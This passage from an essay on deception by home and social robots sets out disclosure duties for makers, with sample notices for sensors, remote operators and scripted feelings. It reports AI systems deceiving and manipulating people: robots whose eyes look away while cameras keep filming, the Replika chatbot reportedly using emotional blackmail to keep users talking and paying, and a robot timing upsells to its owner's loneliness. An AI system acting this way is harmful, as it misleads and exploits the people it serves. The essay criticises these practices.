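The holiday guest has more protection under these laws than under Danaher's definition of deception, which may not cover the cleaning robot because the robot gives no misleading signal. Data protection law applies even without such a signal, so the host, who has collected the guest's image, must tell the guest.

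None of the rules in the table would stop the robot co-worker from complaining that it is sore. The worried colleague could read a notice that the robot is AI and still not know that it can't get sore. Consumer protection rules don't apply because the colleague isn't buying anything. The manipulation ban might apply if the complaint was likely to lead to someone being badly injured while carrying the couch, but that is unlikely with a single piece of furniture. BS 8611 would at least give the designers a reason to ask how colleagues might react to the complaint. The result would be different if a home robot complained of loneliness when its owner tried to cancel a subscription, because the false display could then affect a consumer's decision.

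How well the FTC's test fits a remotely controlled robot depends largely on whether people can buy it, because the test concerns consumers' decisions about products. Guests at Tesla's 2024 event couldn't buy an Optimus, so the test fits that event less well than it would fit a misleading advertisement for NEO. Investors who relied on the Tesla demonstration would have to look to securities law. Someone visiting a NEO owner may get an accurate notice that the robot is AI but not learn from it that a person can also see through the robot's cameras.

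## What designers could be required to disclose

Lawmakers could place two duties on robot makers. A duty not to mislead would forbid cues that give people a false impression, such as eyes that turn away while a camera keeps filming. A duty to inform would go further and require makers to tell people specified facts, even if no cue had misled them.

Rueben and Smart (2016) define a robot's transparency as agreement between what it expresses and what is going on inside it. A maker could comply with the weaker duty by building a robot that expresses very little. The cleaning robot in the holiday house probably complies, because it gives no sign of whether it has a camera, so only the stronger duty would protect the guest.

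That duty needs a limit, because a robot has thousands of properties and guests don't care about most of them. A reasonable rule would require makers to disclose any property that people can't easily notice and that would lead many of them to act differently around the robot if they knew about it. This rule covers a camera behind dark glass but not the number of wheels. It also covers what happens to video from a visible camera, since nobody can tell by looking at a lens whether the video leaves the house.

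### The contents of a disclosure

The table lists six kinds of property that meet this test, with example wording for an imaginary robot. The middle column shows how a maker could mention each property and still leave people uninformed.

| Property | Too vague | More useful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors | "Uses smart sensing" | "Has cameras on the front and back, and a microphone" |
| Data recipients | "We may share data with partners" | "We keep the video for 30 days and send some of it to a company that labels images" |
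| Remote operators | "Expert help available" | "Our employees sometimes steer the robot, and can then see and hear what is near it" |
| Limits of competence | "Results may vary" | "Can't set medication reminders" |
| Feelings | "A new kind of friend" | "We programmed it to say that it missed you, and have no evidence that it did" |
| Persuasive aims | "Learns what you like" | "We trained it to make conversations last longer" |

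Makers should give the most detail about the features people are most likely to misunderstand. *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots* (Windl, Leusmann and colleagues, 2024) cites interviews in which people thought a humanoid robot's camera worked like human eyes and couldn't see behind the robot. The paper's own survey suggests that makers should also disclose where a robot can go. Ninety people rated twelve imaginary assistants, and their privacy concerns rose with each step from a stationary device to one that could move between floors. They could at least put a stationary device in a room where nothing private happened.

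Disclosures about feelings are the hardest to word. A manufacturer that says "this robot has no feelings" sides with Turkle on a question that no manufacturer can settle. Danaher might object even to "we have no evidence that it feels anything", because he would count sufficiently rich and consistent behaviour as evidence. But he and Turkle could both accept a statement about where the display of feeling came from, such as "we programmed it to say that it missed you."

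### Who needs which facts, and when

The buyer, the daily user, the carer and the bystander may be four different people. Buyers need the facts before they pay, including what the robot can't do if they refuse to let it use its camera or human operators. Carers especially need to know what the robot can't do reliably, or they may depend on it to remind a patient to take pills. Bystanders need fewer facts, but they need them sooner. They should be able to tell whether the robot is recording, whether a person is watching through it and how to make it stop.

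Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It's like a pet. . . but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, asked 15 households to design a robot that respected their privacy. The 36 participants, aged 3 to 67, met a robot in a laboratory that looked like a living room. They also considered the privacy of guests and even mail carriers. Some wanted the robot to stay unplugged around guests unless the guests agreed otherwise. One couple said they would tell visitors what the robot could and couldn't do and let them decide whether to see it.

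Several participants proposed a "guest mode." The version that Li and colleagues recommend would protect the household by stopping visitors from seeing its data or giving the robot tasks without permission. To protect guests too, the mode would have to stop the robot from recording them, as some participants suggested.

Makers could disclose lasting facts before the sale and when someone first meets the robot. They could disclose changing facts as they change, such as when a sensor switches on, an operator connects, or an update lets the company use recordings for something new. A notice at the time of purchase can't show whether the camera is on at a given moment, and Windl and colleagues side with privacy experts who want robots to keep people informed about their current state. The robot should also answer truthfully whenever someone asks.

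### Why a manual can't correct a face

If a robot's cameras keep working when its eyes turn away, explaining this in the manual won't stop the eyes from misleading people. Visitors don't read the manual, and an owner who read it a year ago may not think of it when the robot looks away in the bathroom. Leong and Selinger also warn in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* that faces affect people quickly. Dolan (2026), in *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind*, reports on a study in which people were far more likely to think that a highly realistic humanoid robot could act independently and experience emotions if it had eyes.

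A correction should reach the same people as the misleading cue, at the same moment. The printed warning on a car's side mirror that objects are closer than they appear is a good model, because drivers see it exactly when the mirror could mislead them. *The Precautionary Approach to AI* (Blog of the APA, 2025) recommends that makers build comparable warnings into humanlike machines.

A correction can also use the same channel as the cue it corrects. According to a review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, the law professor Ryan Calo suggests putting a picture of eyes above a website's privacy policy. People ignore the text, but the eyes give them a "visceral reminder" that someone is collecting their data. A robot's own eyes could do this by staying open while any camera was filming and closing only when shutters covered every lens. A robot with a rear camera could have a second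 pair of eyes on the back of its head. A remote operator could speak in their own voice instead of the robot's.

The cue also has to suit the sensor. Windl and colleagues asked 22 people in focus groups how a home robot could show that its camera, microphone or internet connection was off, and extracted 86 ideas. They then described one idea to each of 1,720 people, so each idea was rated by about 20 people. A physical cover over the camera got the highest average rating for protecting privacy. A robot that covered its ears with its hands was rated very low, possibly because people realised that its microphones might be somewhere else. One focus group participant said that a robot that covered its eyes should just turn off its camera.

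Eight of the ten best ideas physically disabled something, for example by detaching the microphone. Participants noted that a light, by contrast, is only as trustworthy as the company that controls it. But a robot can't tidy a room with its lenses covered, so it also needs signals for when it is working. Sounds are useful when the robot might be out of sight, such as under a couch.

An important limitation of these ratings is that the descriptions told participants what each signal meant. Crossed arms scored well as a signal that the robot was offline, but a visitor who saw them would be unlikely to guess that meaning. A better test of a disclosure would be to show strangers the robot and ask them what it is recording.

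About half of the households in Li and colleagues' study suggested that the robot could show it wasn't recording by turning its camera away, tilting it towards the ceiling, or making a similar movement. This would be an honest version of the averted eyes, as long as the robot had no other camera.

### Reminders, proof and quality marks

Leong and Selinger call for robots to signal clearly what they are doing. The timing is right, because the signal has to come while the robot is acting. However, a robot could signal that it is filming without disclosing who receives the video, so regulators would still have to specify what the signal must include.

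In *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, Scheutz warns that a hacker could take over a personal robot and use its owner's attachment to sell things. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, he has suggested a law requiring robots to remind users continuously that they are machines without emotions. The Sharkeys doubt that the reminders would stop people from becoming attached, and think they might interfere with the comfort some patients get from a robot pet.

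These two objections partly undercut each other. If reminders don't change how people feel about a robot, patients should keep their comfort, and if reminders do spoil that comfort, they might also weaken attachments. Both objections could still be right about different people. A more serious problem is that the reminder doesn't address Scheutz's own example. An owner can know that her robot is a machine and still not know that somebody is using it to sell her something. When the robot suggests a purchase, telling her "The company earns money if you buy this" would be more useful than another reminder about emotions. That message would have to come from a part of the system that a hacker couldn't alter, though.

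The Sharkeys would rather put the burden of proof on manufacturers and sellers, as with medicines. Companies would have to provide evidence that a robot doesn't cause psychological harm or infringe human rights. Sensitive uses, such as with babies, young children and vulnerable older people, would be illegal unless there was convincing evidence of a benefit. This would protect people who can't be helped by a notice, such as a care home resident who forgets it within minutes.

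Companies could run trials with older people, as researchers have with Paro. But the Sharkeys consider it unethical to leave babies with robots as an experiment, so companies could hardly collect the evidence for robot nannies. The default ban on robot nannies might never end, which may be the right result.

The Sharkeys also propose a quality mark for robots that have passed ethical checks. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics had piloted a mark based on eight principles, including privacy, transparency and well-being, and the Sharkeys suggest adding the risks of deception to these. A mark would help buyers who don't have time to compare long disclosures. It would be less useful to visitors, who don't see the packaging, and it could mislead anyone who took it to mean that the robot doesn't record. It works best as a summary of a disclosure that people can read in full.

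### Four levels of humanlike design

Babel and colleagues sort robots and chatbots into levels by what the machines claim about themselves. Each level adds a claim to those of the level before. The draft framework is meant to make designers justify their choices, not to serve as a rulebook.

| Level of deception | What the system claims | Example | Permitted uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: none | Neither humanlikeness nor agency | A vacuum cleaner that doesn't speak | Cleaning, delivery, search and rescue |
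| 1: transparent | Humanlikeness, with reminders that it is a machine | An assistant that says "I am just a robot" when it recommends something | Most applications, including information and routine services |
| 2: implicit | Agency as well, without correcting people who read more into it | A reading companion that says "I learn so much when you read to me!" | Only with a strong reason, such as better learning or a healthier life |
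| 3: explicit | Selfhood as well, including emotions or desires | A robot that tells someone "I will miss you if you die" | Rare life-or-death cases, such as preventing a suicide until human help arrives |

A single sentence can change the level. A vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" moves from Level 0 to Level 3, but drops to Level 1 if it adds that it was joking and can't really love things. This seems to make it too easy to lower the level. A companion robot could express love all day and correct itself once in the evening, when its owner may already have cancelled dinner with a friend because of what it said.

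Babel and colleagues want explicit consent at every level, from the user or a guardian. The machine would discuss with the person who is involved, what the system is for, which methods it may use and what could go wrong, with example scenarios, rather than leaving the details in a user agreement. This is a good way to inform an owner, but it suits Level 3 less well, because a stranger in a suicidal crisis can't sit through such a conversation and may never have had one with the robot before.

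The framework is limited as a disclosure duty mainly because it grades only claims to be humanlike. The cleaning robot in the holiday house secretly films the guest, yet it is at Level 0, the most honest level. A regulator who adopted the four levels would need separate rules for sensors, data and operators.

### What disclosure could cost

Disclosure could make people cooperate less with robots, which could leave the people worse off too. In prisoner's dilemma games by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), which Sætra cites, people cooperated less with bots that were identified as machines. But a player in such a game may mistake an undisclosed bot for a person, whereas someone looking at a robot usually knows it is a machine. The games are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a robot disclosed its camera.

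The evidence from robots is less direct. Babel and colleagues describe an experiment in which a NAO, a small humanoid robot, tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. Saying "it would make me happy if you used my guess" worked significantly better than saying that its computer vision system had counted the beans. Babel and colleagues also cite research that casts doubt on whether a robot can be an effective tutor or companion if it is open about its lack of agency.

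So honesty may reduce a robot's influence. But the two remarks about the jelly beans differ in more than honesty, and people don't obviously benefit from adopting a guess to please a robot. In a clearer experiment, one robot would give everyone the same advice, and only some people would hear a disclosure first.

A robot can still be useful when people know it has a remote operator. In Li and colleagues' study, a researcher in the room controlled the robot and told the households this early on. They still interacted with it and asked it to act out their ideas. However, they had volunteered to do this, and the study had no comparison group that didn't know about the operator.

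Disclosure can also reduce a robot's therapeutic benefit. If a woman with dementia believes that Paro likes her, staff who keep contradicting her may take away a comfort. This is a reason to allow exceptions for disclosures about feelings, but a much weaker reason to conceal a microphone, because the seal comforts her just as much when her son and the nurses know what it records. The law could excuse makers from reminding such patients that a robot may feel nothing, but still require them to tell carers everything. A patient who becomes frightened whenever she hears about a camera is a harder case, which needs an individual decision rather than a general exemption for makers.

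People also stop paying attention to notices they see too often. One participant in Li and colleagues' study said that having to keep telling a robot not to collect data would be "a little too much." Makers can reduce the problem by announcing only changes. A closed camera shutter doesn't need an announcement, since anyone can look and see that it's closed.

Disclosure can reduce privacy, because a robot might have to recognise faces or voices to give each person the right notice about data collection, and so collect more data about visitors. Many households in the study wanted their robot to recognise people, but some were uncomfortable with it collecting data on guests without permission. The solution is to give the visitor's notice to everyone the robot hasn't enrolled as a user, without trying to identify them.

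Finally, manufacturers may object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Most of the facts in the first table reveal little to a competitor, who can buy the robot and take it apart. A company can disclose that it trained a robot to lengthen conversations without publishing the training method. It has a better argument for keeping secret how often operators take over, because rivals could use that figure to judge how good its software is. But buyers could also use it to judge the software, and to know how often a stranger will be looking around their home. The company could give buyers a range, such as "usually two to five times a week," and give the exact figures to a regulator in confidence.

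### Disclosures for a home robot

Suppose a woman buys a home robot for herself and her six-year-old son. It has a microphone and two cameras, one on each side of its head. An employee of the manufacturer steers it when it gets stuck. It has an affectionate voice and tells people that it missed them.

Before she orders it, the woman could read this:

> This robot has cameras on its front and back, and a microphone. It sends us video and sound, which we keep for 30 days. When it gets stuck, one of our employees may steer it, usually two to five times a week. That person can see and hear whatever is near the robot. You can refuse this steering, but the robot will leave some jobs unfinished. It can't be relied on to look after a child or call for help. We wrote its affectionate remarks, partly because customers who like them keep their subscriptions for longer. We have no evidence that it feels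 anything.

When she sets the robot up, it could go through the same points in conversation, as Babel and colleagues propose, and ask about particular situations, such as whether an operator may connect while someone is in the bathroom. Her answer would become a setting. If the company later wants to keep the video for longer, it should ask her again instead of changing the terms.

The robot could tell her son:

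> I'm a machine. When my eyes are open, I can see you, and I can see behind me too. When my face is orange, a grown-up far away is driving me. They can see you and hear you. I say that I missed you because the people who made me wrote that for me to say. If you get hurt, go and find your mum.

A six-year-old may forget what orange means, so the operator should begin by saying, in their own voice, "Hello, I'm Sam. I'm a person, and I'm driving the robot now." This also avoids a problem with automatic announcements that the robot isn't human, which are misleading while a person is speaking through it. The mother needs to repeat the explanation from time to time and ask the boy what he thinks the robot can see.

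For visitors, a sign by the front door and a spoken notice could be much shorter:

> This robot records video and sound. If its face is orange, a person is watching and listening. Pressing the button on its head covers its cameras and turns off its microphone.

The button should close shutters over both lenses, disconnect the microphone, and close the robot's eyelids, so that the visitor doesn't have to trust a light. An operator shouldn't be able to reopen the shutters remotely. The visitor's notice leaves out the affectionate remarks because the robot could use a neutral voice with people it hasn't enrolled. If it did make such remarks to visitors, such as telling a plumber that it had missed him, the notice would have to disclose them.

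A visitor who presses the button may annoy an owner who wants the camera for security. The owner can send the robot to another room or ask the visitor to leave, but shouldn't be able to disable the button secretly. Someone who can't easily refuse, such as a cleaner who needs the work, would learn about the camera from the notice but still have no power to bargain with the owner, so rules on workplace surveillance might have to protect them.

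### Manipulation after full disclosure

The woman now knows a lot about her robot, but the manufacturer could still manipulate her. According to Babel and colleagues, researchers have recorded the companion chatbot Replika using emotional blackmail to keep people talking and get them to pay for upgrades. A robot could do the same even after telling its owner who wrote its lines, because she may know that its hurt voice is scripted and still find it hard to cancel.

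The manufacturer could also use recordings that the robot has disclosed it makes. It might learn from them that she is lonely on Sunday evenings and have the robot suggest a more expensive subscription then. She knows that the robot records her and that the company wants her to keep paying, but she may not connect those facts with the timing. Even a general notice such as "we use recordings to choose when to make offers" wouldn't help her much when she gets a particular offer on a bad evening.

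Candour can be a way to influence people. A robot that often says "I'm only a machine, so I have no reason to lie to you" reminds its owner of what it is, as a Level 1 system should. But it also draws a false conclusion from that true statement, inviting her to trust advice that a company with plenty of reasons to mislead her may have written.

Rules about conduct could deal with these cases better than longer notices. The Sharkeys suggest a law to stop robots that pose as friends from using people's data to manipulate them, for instance into buying advertised products. A simple version could forbid a robot to mention its own feelings or use what it knows about its owner's feelings while it is selling something or the owner is trying to cancel a subscription. An inspector could check this by trying to cancel a few subscriptions, without deciding whether the robot feels anything or what its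 designers intended.
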